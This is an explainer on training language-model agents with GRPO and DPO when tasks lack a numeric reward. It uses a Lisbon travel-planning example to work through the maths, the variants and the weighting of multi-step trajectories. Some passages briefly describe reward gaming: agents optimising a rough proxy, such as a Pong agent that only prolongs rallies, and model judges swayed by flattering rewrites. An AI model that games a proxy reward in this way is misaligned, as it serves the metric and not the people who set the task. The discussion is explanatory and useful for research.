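# GRPO and DPO for training language-model agents on multi-step tasks without a clear numeric reward

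## What makes a reward hard to define, and what can be used instead?

A language-model agent is a language model that can take actions, such as calling a search engine, running code or querying a database, and use the results to choose its next action. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives feedback and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. A program can supply that feedback as a number, called the reward, when the task is an arithmetic problem or a piece of code with tests, but nobody has a formula for scoring a travel plan or a research report.

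Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several attempts at the same task, scores each, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of attempts in which a person or a model has picked the better one, and trains the agent to make that one more likely relative to the other. When there is no formula for computing the reward, both methods need a substitute, and the choice of substitute depends on why there is no formula.

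### One request, eight attempts

Suppose a user asks an agent to plan three days in Lisbon for two adults and a grandmother who cannot manage steep hills, with €900 to spend once they arrive. The agent has a search tool and a map tool, and in training it makes eight separate attempts at this request and produces eight different plans. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on similar travel requests with tools, budgets and time windows, and some runs used eight attempts per request.

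The language model in training is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$: a rule that gives each possible next action a probability, with $\theta$ standing for the model's adjustable weights. Whatever answers its actions is the environment, here the two tools and the websites behind them. The full record of one attempt is a trajectory, which Zhang and colleagues write as

$$\tau = [z_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, z_K, a_K, o_K, y]$$

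where $z_k$ is the model's reasoning at step $k$, $a_k$ its tool call, $o_k$ the tool's reply, and $y$ the final plan. The reward $r(x,\tau)$ is then a number for how well trajectory $\tau$ served request $x$.

Formally, all this is a sequence of states and actions. The state is the whole situation at a given moment, including facts the agent has not seen, such as which hotels still have rooms. The agent sees only part of it and acts on what it has seen so far. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey, use this framework to mark agents off from chat models. In ordinary preference training there is one state, the prompt, and one action, the complete response, and then the episode is over. An agent's action leads to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the agent acts again, and training maximises an expected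 sum over all $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} R_T\right]$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward for step $k$, which is often zero until the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fixed transcripts, where the next input is the same whatever the model replies, from live interaction, where the reply changes what comes next. In live interaction, an agent choosing a hotel learns that it is at the top of a staircase only if it checks gradients on the map. If the agent doesn't check, the stored record of its attempt lacks the map's reply, and no amount of training on that record will supply it.

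The last piece is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model, usually from just before this stage of training. The standard objective rewards good trajectories and charges for drifting away from that copy:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,\tau)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities have moved, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the model may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. *AgentMath* (2025), which applies GRPO to a tool-using mathematics agent, drops the penalty to allow more exploration.

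### Four reasons a reward is hard to write

**No correct answer exists** for a three-day Lisbon itinerary, so the agent's plan can't be checked against one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write "scrambled" as a function of the robot's sensors, and a robot trained on a rough approximation tends to maximise that instead of doing what the designer wanted. Similarly, if the Lisbon agent is rewarded for sights per day, it will plan days that keep the grandmother on her feet for eleven hours.

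**Quality has several dimensions that trade off.** Someone who can grade each dimension still has to combine the grades. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues measured how often each model's research reports beat a fixed baseline on seven criteria. xAI's Grok-4 won 39.2% of comparisons on accuracy and 17.5% on clarity, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won 28.3% on accuracy and 38.6% on clarity. Which model wrote the better reports depends on how much weight clarity gets, and whoever designs a reward function has to choose that weight before training starts.

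**Success shows only at the end.** The reward may be a good measure of success, but the agent receives it only once, after the last step. The agents in *AgentGym-RL* (2025) receive a single score between 0 and 1 when the interaction finishes. Those in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), which call tools and write code, receive a reward only for completing the task. Grading every step can mislead, because a step's value may depend on what follows. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) point out that a chatbot that asks for more details seems worse than one that answers at once, until the rater sees what the user says next. Switching from scores to comparisons does not solve this problem, since a rater can judge whether plan A beats plan B only when both plans are complete.

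**Success could be checked, but nobody has built the check.** A script could check much of the Lisbon plan by adding up the prices, looking up opening hours and measuring the climb between stops. Sometimes a simple proxy is enough. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes SWE-RL, a system for repairing software whose reward came from a rule that compared the model's patch with the known fix. A patch can differ from the known fix and still work, so the rule is only a proxy for a working repair, yet the trained model solved 41.0% of a human-verified set of real software issues. If a missing check is the only obstacle, it usually makes sense to write one, because a fixed check gives the same result every time, unlike a human or model judge.

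The Lisbon request has all four problems, and they need different treatment. A script can check the budget, but because the verdict comes late, training also needs a way to share credit among the steps. Somebody still has to judge the rest of each plan, and they can be asked either to grade each plan or to choose between plans.

### Comparing and grading

People are often better at comparing items than at scoring them. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments with 100 crowd workers each. Workers were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items, and the researchers converted the numbers into implied choices to compare error rates. Direct choices had fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, direct choices had a 17% error rate and took a median of 84 seconds,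 compared with 46% and 305 seconds for numbers.

The usual explanation, which *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) gives for judging dialogue systems, is that a grade requires the judge to hold a constant standard across everything they see, while a choice requires only the two items in front of them. Shah and colleagues add that people evidently do not compare by first scoring each item in their heads, or the two error rates would match. The advantage does vary a lot, though. It was smallest for rating advertising taglines, 29% against 31%, and of the seven tasks that is probably the one most like judging a travel plan. (Taglines have no true score, so "error" there means disagreement between workers.)

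More recent evidence on matters of taste is more favorable to comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each category. Each expert both rated and compared the same paintings. Agreement between experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and the gap tended to be larger on more subjective dimensions, such as artistic conception.

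A comparison provides only one bit of information, whereas a rating from 0 to 100 could in principle provide more than six. Shah and colleagues show that the error of the final estimates falls at the same rate with the number of judgements for both methods, so comparisons give better estimates only if their noise is low enough. Comparisons also have no absolute scale, so a judge who ranks the eight Lisbon plans will name a winner even if all eight exceed the budget. Zhao and colleagues had to anchor their comparisons with ratings on which the experts agreed closely.

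It is less clear whether any of this carries over to language models as judges. *ArenaRL*, by Zhang and colleagues, provides evidence that it does. A model judge's separate scores for similar trajectories bunched together, between 0.8 and 0.9 for example, and the differences were no larger than the judge's own random noise. There is also evidence against. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers that a model judge had rejected, making them sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This flipped about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of verdicts based on separate scores. On answers of equal quality, the pairwise judges declared a tie at most 7.3% of the time, while separate scores were identical in 85% to 93% of cases.

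These two findings may have the same cause. A judge that evaluates one answer at a time is coarse, so it misses small differences between answers, whether or not they matter. The judges in the second study were open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, which are weak by current standards, so the exact rates may not hold for the judges a developer would use now. Even so, the evidence for using comparisons is solid for human judges but only suggestive for models.

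### From choices to hidden scores

To learn from choices, a training method needs some account of how they relate to quality. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each item has a hidden score, and that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

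Suppose Lisbon plan A has a hidden score of 2 and plan B a score of 1. Then $P(A \succ B) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$, so a judge picks A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result because the probability depends only on the difference, so comparisons can't establish an absolute scale. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. They applied it to clips of behaviour by adding up the hidden reward over every step. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one option is much better.

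The Bradley–Terry model is an assumption that can be false. If plan C scores 0, the formula implies that A beats C about 88% of the time. But real judges may prefer A to B for its price, B to C for its pace, and C to A for its food. No set of hidden scores can reproduce a majority for each of those three choices. Lang and colleagues therefore dropped the hidden scores and trained directly on the probability that one whole conversation beats another. In their test, where one model taught a topic to another, this did better than fitting a reward to the same kind of preferences. Most work, including DPO, still assumes Bradley–Terry.

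### Two separate choices

Choosing between GRPO and DPO involves at least two decisions. The first is whether feedback takes the form of scores or comparisons. The second is whether the attempts come from a fixed dataset (offline training) or from the current model as it trains (online training).

| | Offline: fixed dataset | Online: the current model's own attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Scores** | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO with a checker |
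| **Comparisons** | Standard DPO | Online DPO; GRPO with rankings |

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in the top left, samples answers from the starting model, keeps the correct ones and trains on those. The columns follow *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO and classes DPO as offline and GRPO as online. Semi-online training, which occasionally refreshes the attempts, falls between the columns.

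Standard DPO learns from preferences between pre-collected attempts, while GRPO with a checker learns from scores on fresh attempts. An experiment comparing them therefore changes both the type of feedback and the source of the attempts. If GRPO performs better, the result alone cannot show whether the scores or the fresh attempts made the difference.

The rows are not strictly separate, because either kind of feedback can be converted into the other. *DeepSeekMath* turns scores into comparisons by using a rule that checks answers to build its DPO pairs. *ArenaRL* does the reverse, having a judge compare trajectories and then converting the resulting ranks into evenly spaced numbers that GRPO can use. Each row records what the judge or checker originally produced, even if it was later converted.

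### How the two methods arrived

This line of work began with Christiano and colleagues in 2017. They had people choose between pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They fitted a reward model to the choices and trained the agent against it while collecting new comparisons. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Results were poor when the comparisons came only from the start of training. One Pong agent trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played endless rallies.

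Language-model developers turned this into a three-stage recipe: fine-tune on good examples, fit a reward model to human comparisons, then optimise against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO could replace the last two stages with one. It trains the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. They tested it with models of up to 6 billion parameters on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, none of which involved an environment that responds to the model's actions.

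GRPO uses less memory than PPO because it doesn't need a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward to expect. *SignalReasoner* (2026) estimates that training a critic roughly doubles the GPU memory needed. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, replaced the critic with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question, using 64 answers to each of about 144,000 mathematics questions. GRPO has never required a verifiable reward, only a number for each attempt, which can come from any source. Although people now associate it with fixed checkers, the rewards in the first version came from a learned reward model, which had itself learned from checks on the answers.

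DeepSeek then used GRPO for its reasoning model R1, and the method spread quickly. The 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues lists nearly twenty methods derived from it, at least one designed for multi-turn interaction. The same survey describes ETO, a 2024 method that applies DPO to agents by pairing their successful trajectories with failed ones. During 2025, researchers applied GRPO to software repair, tool-assisted mathematics and other multi-turn tasks, mostly with some check on the outcome. In January 2026, *ArenaRL* applied GRPO to travel planning and research reports, which have no such check, and replaced the judge's scores with a tournament.

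## How does GRPO learn from scores?

GRPO's arithmetic is the same whether the scores come from a script, a learned reward model or a judge. For the simplest case, suppose a script gives 1 to each Lisbon plan that costs less than €900 and avoids steep climbs, and 0 to every other plan. Two of the eight plans pass.

### One update, step by step

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook chapter on training language models, reduces the whole family of methods to one line:

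$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Moving the model's weights along the gradient on the right makes action $a_t$ more likely in situation $s_t$. $\Psi_t$ measures how good the action was. Training makes the action more likely if $\Psi_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. In a language model, the smallest action is a token, which is a word or part of a word. The methods differ mainly in how they compute $\Psi_t$.

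Using the raw score works poorly. If a judge scored the eight plans between 60 and 90, training would raise the probability of all of them, and the good plans would become more likely relative to the bad ones only slowly. So these methods subtract a baseline, the model's usual score on this request, and call the difference the advantage. A baseline that doesn't depend on the action introduces no bias, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 and the baseline's effect on the update therefore averages to zero. Subtracting it keeps the average update the same but makes individual updates less noisy.

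PPO gets its baseline from the critic, also called a value network. Besides taking up memory, the critic is hard to train well, according to *DeepSeekMath*, because it has to predict the final reward at every token even though the reward arrives only at the last one. GRPO gets its baseline by sampling instead. The average score of the eight Lisbon attempts estimates what the current model earns on the Lisbon request, so GRPO doesn't need a critic. However, the model must make several attempts at every request. Also, all the tokens in an attempt share one baseline, whereas a critic could lower its estimate halfway through an attempt that had started to go wrong.

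The group average depends partly on the attempt being scored, because it includes that attempt's own score. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is harmless. Subtracting the average of all $G$ scores from an attempt's score gives $(G-1)/G$ times the result of subtracting the average of the other $G-1$. With eight attempts, that factor is 7/8, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

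GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In the example, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A passing plan gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a failing plan gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. (Some implementations divide by $G-1$ when computing the variance, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.) Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage.

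The rest of the formula limits how far the model moves. Attempts are expensive to generate, so trainers usually split a batch into portions and update the model after each one. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the attempts. GRPO tracks the difference with a probability ratio for each token $w_{i,t}$, the $t$-th token of attempt $i$:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(w_{i,t} \mid x, w_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(w_{i,t} \mid x, w_{i,<t})}$$

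With $L_i$ for the number of tokens in attempt $i$, the full objective is

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it. In a passing plan, the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 0.12, and in a failing plan, it stops rewarding decreases at 0.08. The minimum makes the limit one-sided, so if a token in a passing plan has dropped to 0.05, the update still raises its probability. Clipping had no effect in *DeepSeekMath*, which made only one update per batch, so the ratio was always 1. *DAPO* (2025), a later system from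 ByteDance and Tsinghua University, made 16 updates per batch.

The last term charges for leaving the reference model:

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

The penalty is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. It is 0.19 for a token that has become twice as likely as under the reference model and 0.31 for one that has become half as likely, before multiplication by $\beta$, which was 0.04 in the original GRPO. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, found that the penalty's value estimates the usual KL divergence, but once training has settled it acts like the reverse divergence, which averages over what the reference model would write. The policy is therefore penalized most when it stops producing outputs that the reference model would have produced.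 Many later systems, including DAPO, drop the penalty.

### Groups that agree teach nothing

When scores are 0 or 1 and $k$ of the $G$ attempts pass, the mean is $k/G$ and the variance is $\frac{k}{G}\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)$, so

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

For groups of eight this gives:

| Plans that pass | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
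| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

A lone success gets a large advantage, but there is only one of it. Bay and Yearick prove that these effects combine in a simple way. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, and averaging over each attempt as a whole, the update from one group is exactly

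$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-})$$

where $\bar{s}_{+}$ is the average direction that makes the passing attempts more likely and $\bar{s}_{-}$ is the same for the failing ones. The example confirms it: the two passes carry a total weight of 2 × 1.73/8 = 0.43 upwards and the six failures 6 × 0.58/8 = 0.43 downwards. So the standard deviation GRPO divides by is also the multiplier on what the group teaches. It is largest when half the attempts pass.

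If all eight plans pass or all eight fail, the formula gives 0/0, which implementations treat as zero. Only the KL penalty, if there is one, then changes the model. Such unanimous groups are common. A model that passes 25% of the time produces one in about 10% of groups, and a model that passes 5% of the time produces one in about 66%. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates. They also calculate that, for the average update to reach 95% of what an unlimited group would give, a request needs 11 attempts if the model passes half the time and 69 if it passes 5% of the time.

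*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted usable updates in real training runs with groups of eight. The hardest prompts produced a usable update on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts. When hard prompts contributed, dividing by the standard deviation scaled their updates up about 17% more than those from easy prompts. The hard prompts contributed little because their groups rarely had mixed scores, not because of the formula.

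On open-ended tasks, a judge who scores plans out of 100 will seldom give all eight plans in a group the same score, so almost every group produces an update, even when the differences in score don't reflect differences in quality.

### Only differences within the group count

Suppose a judge adds 10 to every score, or marks out of 100 instead of out of 1. In general, replace each score $r_i$ with $a r_i + b$, where $a$ is positive. The mean becomes $a\mu + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so

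$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

and no advantage changes. This is why it makes no difference that *DAPO* scores wrong answers −1 where other systems use 0. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the equality is very slightly off in practice.)

This is convenient for tasks without a natural unit of quality, since nobody has to decide what a score of 70 means. A generous judge and a harsh one give the same training signal if they agree on the relative gaps. But the advantages don't reflect how good the group is overall. If all eight Lisbon plans are terrible, the least terrible one still gets a positive advantage. And if the scores run only from 0.80 to 0.82, the division stretches that range as far as it would stretch 0 to 1, along with any noise in the judge's scores. With groups of two, the size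 of the gap has no effect. Vojnovic and Yun point out that the better attempt gets +1 and the worse one −1, which brings GRPO close to learning from pairs.

The invariance applies only to the total score. If that score is the sum of marks for price, pace and food, doubling the food marks can change which plans score highest.

### What Dr. GRPO, DAPO and GSPO change

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that two of GRPO's divisions distort what the model learns. Their version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both.

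Dividing by $L_i$ spreads an attempt's advantage over its tokens. A failing plan of 6,000 tokens gets a third as much penalty per token as a failing plan of 2,000, so training favours longer failures. Among successes, short ones get the larger push per token. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even as the reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and produced substantially shorter wrong answers. Some of the growth in answer length that people had often read as a sign of learning to reason was probably an artefact of the averaging. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers ran longer than right ones under GRPO's averaging, in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes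 the symptom as a gradual rise in length without a rise in accuracy.

The case against dividing by the standard deviation is weaker. Liu and colleagues object that it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the multiplier on a group's update is $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma$. A group with one pass in eight then counts for 44% as much as an evenly split group, compared with 66% under GRPO. Both methods therefore give more weight to even splits, and the effect is stronger in Dr. GRPO. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out the division shrinks the advantage of a lone success in a group of eight almost threefold.

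Bay and Yearick show that Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, maximises the plain success rate $p$, while GRPO with large groups maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. This function rises steeply near 0 and 1, so going from 2% to 4% increases it more than going from 50% to 52%. In their simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, where Dr. GRPO stalled. Calling the division a bias therefore assumes that the average success rate is the right target, and a developer who wants progress on hard requests may prefer to keep it. Without the division, the scale of the scores matters again, because a judge marking out of 100 produces advantages a hundred times as large as one marking out of 1.

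DAPO came out of a disappointing attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's results. Plain GRPO brought a 32-billion-parameter model to 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model. The developers of *DAPO* made these changes:

- They raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one alone. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 under the old limit, while a token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which is no limit at all. The old rule therefore held back rare choices and let common ones harden, and the model's attempts at some questions became nearly identical.
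- They discarded unanimous groups and kept sampling until the batch was full of mixed ones, which they call dynamic sampling.
- They averaged the loss over all the tokens in the group instead of within each answer first, so that each token counts equally however long its answer is.
- They stopped treating answers that hit the length limit as simply wrong. At first they left those answers out of the loss, and later they added a penalty that grows gradually as an answer nears the limit.

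With all of these changes, the model reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. Dynamic sampling helped most, raising the score from 42% to 50%, while token averaging added only one point, though the developers say it made training more stable. They added the changes cumulatively, so the gain from each might have been different in another order. Dynamic sampling is more wasteful for an agent than for a mathematics model, because every discarded attempt has already made its searches and tool calls.

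GSPO, or group sequence policy optimisation, changes the probability ratio. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that GRPO misuses it. Reweighting by a ratio corrects for stale data only on average over many samples, and GRPO has just one sample of each token at each position, so the ratio mostly adds noise, and the noise builds up over long answers. The reward belongs to the whole answer, so they compute one ratio for the whole answer:

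$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(w_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(w_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/L_i}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and GSPO uses it to decide whether to clip or keep the entire answer. The mean varies less than the individual token ratios, so GSPO's clipping limits are much tighter, at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for the GRPO baseline.

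GSPO mainly benefits mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts, called experts, for each token. In one such model with 30 billion parameters, a single update changed about 10% of the experts used for a given answer, and the token ratios fluctuated sharply. GRPO converged only when Zheng and colleagues forced the updated model to reuse the old model's choice of experts. GSPO trained stably without this step and learned faster than GRPO, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

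Their explanation may be only partly right. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a mixture-of-experts model of the same size with GSPO's clipping but without using the ratio as a weight, and the learning curves mostly overlapped with those of full GSPO. The benefit seems to come from clipping whole answers.

Clipping by the whole sequence is a problem for agents. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that when a long trajectory crosses the clipping limit, GSPO discards every token in it, including those from steps where the model has hardly changed. A large change at one step can also escape clipping if the average over the trajectory stays within the limit. Zheng and colleagues' variant for multi-turn training allows a different advantage for each token, but it still clips by the whole sequence.

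### When an attempt has many steps

A Lisbon trajectory contains text the model didn't write, such as search results and map replies. The probability of the whole record splits into two parts:

$$\log P(\tau \mid x) = \sum_{\text{model's tokens}} \log \pi_\theta(w_t \mid \cdot) \;+\; \sum_{\text{environment's replies}} \log P_{\text{env}}(o_k \mid \cdot)$$

The second part doesn't depend on the model's weights, so its gradient is zero and the update should exclude it. In practice, trainers do this with a mask, which multiplies each token's loss by 1 if the model wrote it and by 0 otherwise. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, counts only the tokens the model wrote in both the loss and the length. Without a mask, a passing plan would train the model to produce the map tool's replies itself, and a failing plan would train it not to. The model still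 reads the masked text when it chooses its next action.

The rest of the algorithm stays the same, with the whole trajectory treated as the answer. *AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to use websites from screenshots, follows the usual practice of giving every token in every step of a trajectory the same advantage. If a passing Lisbon attempt included three pointless searches, they also get an advantage of +1.73. Giving steps separate credit requires an addition to the algorithm.

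The averaging rule matters more here than in mathematics because trajectories differ more in length. Bai and colleagues' agents took 5.1 steps on average when they succeeded and 12.5 when they failed, mostly because failing meant running out of steps. Standard multi-step GRPO divides each trajectory's loss by its number of steps, so each token of a success counted about 2.4 times as much as each token of a failure. The agents kept notes as they worked, and under this rule the notes grew longer and longer. Bai and colleagues then divided by a constant, 10, instead of the number of steps. Success on test tasks stayed about the same, and the agents used fewer steps and fewer tokens per step.

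Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues instead gave every trajectory the same total weight. Long records strain a model's context, so many systems split a trajectory into rows, one per turn, each with a shortened history. In one pair of attempts at a task from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household chores, the successful attempt took 14 turns and 1,663 tokens, and the failed one took 50 turns and 6,446 tokens. A system that averages the group's scores over rows counts the failure 50 times and the success 14 times, so it gets a mean of 0.22 instead of 0.5. A system that averages the loss over tokens gives the failure 79.5% of the weight.

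Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues corrected these separately and together. One correction counts each trajectory's score once when computing the mean and standard deviation. The other averages the loss within each trajectory first and then across trajectories. They trained models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 150 updates, with 16 tasks per update and eight attempts per task, using one random seed for the main results. Success rates on ALFWorld at the end were:

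| | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither correction | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| Each score counted once | 38.3% | 61.7% |
| Equal weight per trajectory | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| Both | 82.8% | 81.2% |

Counting each score once is the right way to compute a mean, but this change probably does so much damage by itself because the two errors partly cancel. Suppose two successes take 14 turns each and six failures take 50 each. Counting by rows gives a mean of 0.09, which makes the advantage of a success very large and that of a failure very small, and this offsets the failures' greater length. If the mean is corrected but the weights are not, the failures outweigh the successes by more than three to one, so most of each update makes sampled actions less likely. *CWM* (2025), which describes a code-generation model trained without dividing by length, reports a similar imbalance. Longer trajectories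 failed more often, so most tokens had a negative advantage, and the developers switched to a weighted mean of the returns.

This seems to conflict with the results of Bai and colleagues, whose rule also combines one score per trajectory with more weight for long attempts, but whose agents performed no worse for it. Their model was larger, at 8 billion parameters, their failed attempts were only about two and a half times as long as their successful ones, and they discarded groups in which every attempt got the same score. Any of these might explain the difference, and the main comparisons in both papers rest on single runs.

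Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with two more seeds. On ALFWorld with the 3-billion-parameter model, the two corrections together raised average success from 70.3% to 86.3%, and success rose with both seeds. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where failed attempts are not reliably longer than successful ones, success in the main runs rose from 65.6% to 70.3% with the smaller model but fell from 64.8% to 57.0% with the larger one. Equal weighting therefore looks most useful when failure usually means running out of turns. A developer can check this before choosing a rule by comparing the lengths of passing and failing attempts.

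## How does DPO learn from pairs, and what changes when a task has many steps?

DPO needs only a judgment that one attempt is better than another, whereas GRPO needs a numeric score for every attempt. The original derivation of DPO covers one prompt and one response, so the simplest case is the Lisbon request without tools. The model writes two plans from memory, and a judge prefers one, $y^+$, to the other, $y^-$.

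### From a hidden reward to a loss

Suppose for the moment that somebody knows the reward $r(x,y)$ of every response $y$ to a prompt $x$. With the usual penalty for leaving the reference model, training should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues took from earlier work:

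$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to 1. No other policy does better because the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy $\pi$ affects only the KL term, which is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise.

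Suppose the reference model writes two plans equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. If $\beta$ is 1, the best policy writes the better plan 73% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it writes that plan more than 99.99% of the time.

In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

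$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The reward is now a log-ratio plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both plans answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels, and the chance that the judge prefers $y^+$ is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

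DPO replaces $\pi^*$ with the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and minimises $-\log P$ over the dataset of pairs. The constraint against drifting away from the reference model comes in through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the ratios, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. The loss has no separate term for it.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can drop $Z(x)$, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. Adding a constant to every score in a group has no effect in GRPO either. Rescaling the scores also has no effect in GRPO, but it matters in DPO, where $\beta$ sets how large a log-ratio corresponds to a given difference in reward.

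### One pair, worked through

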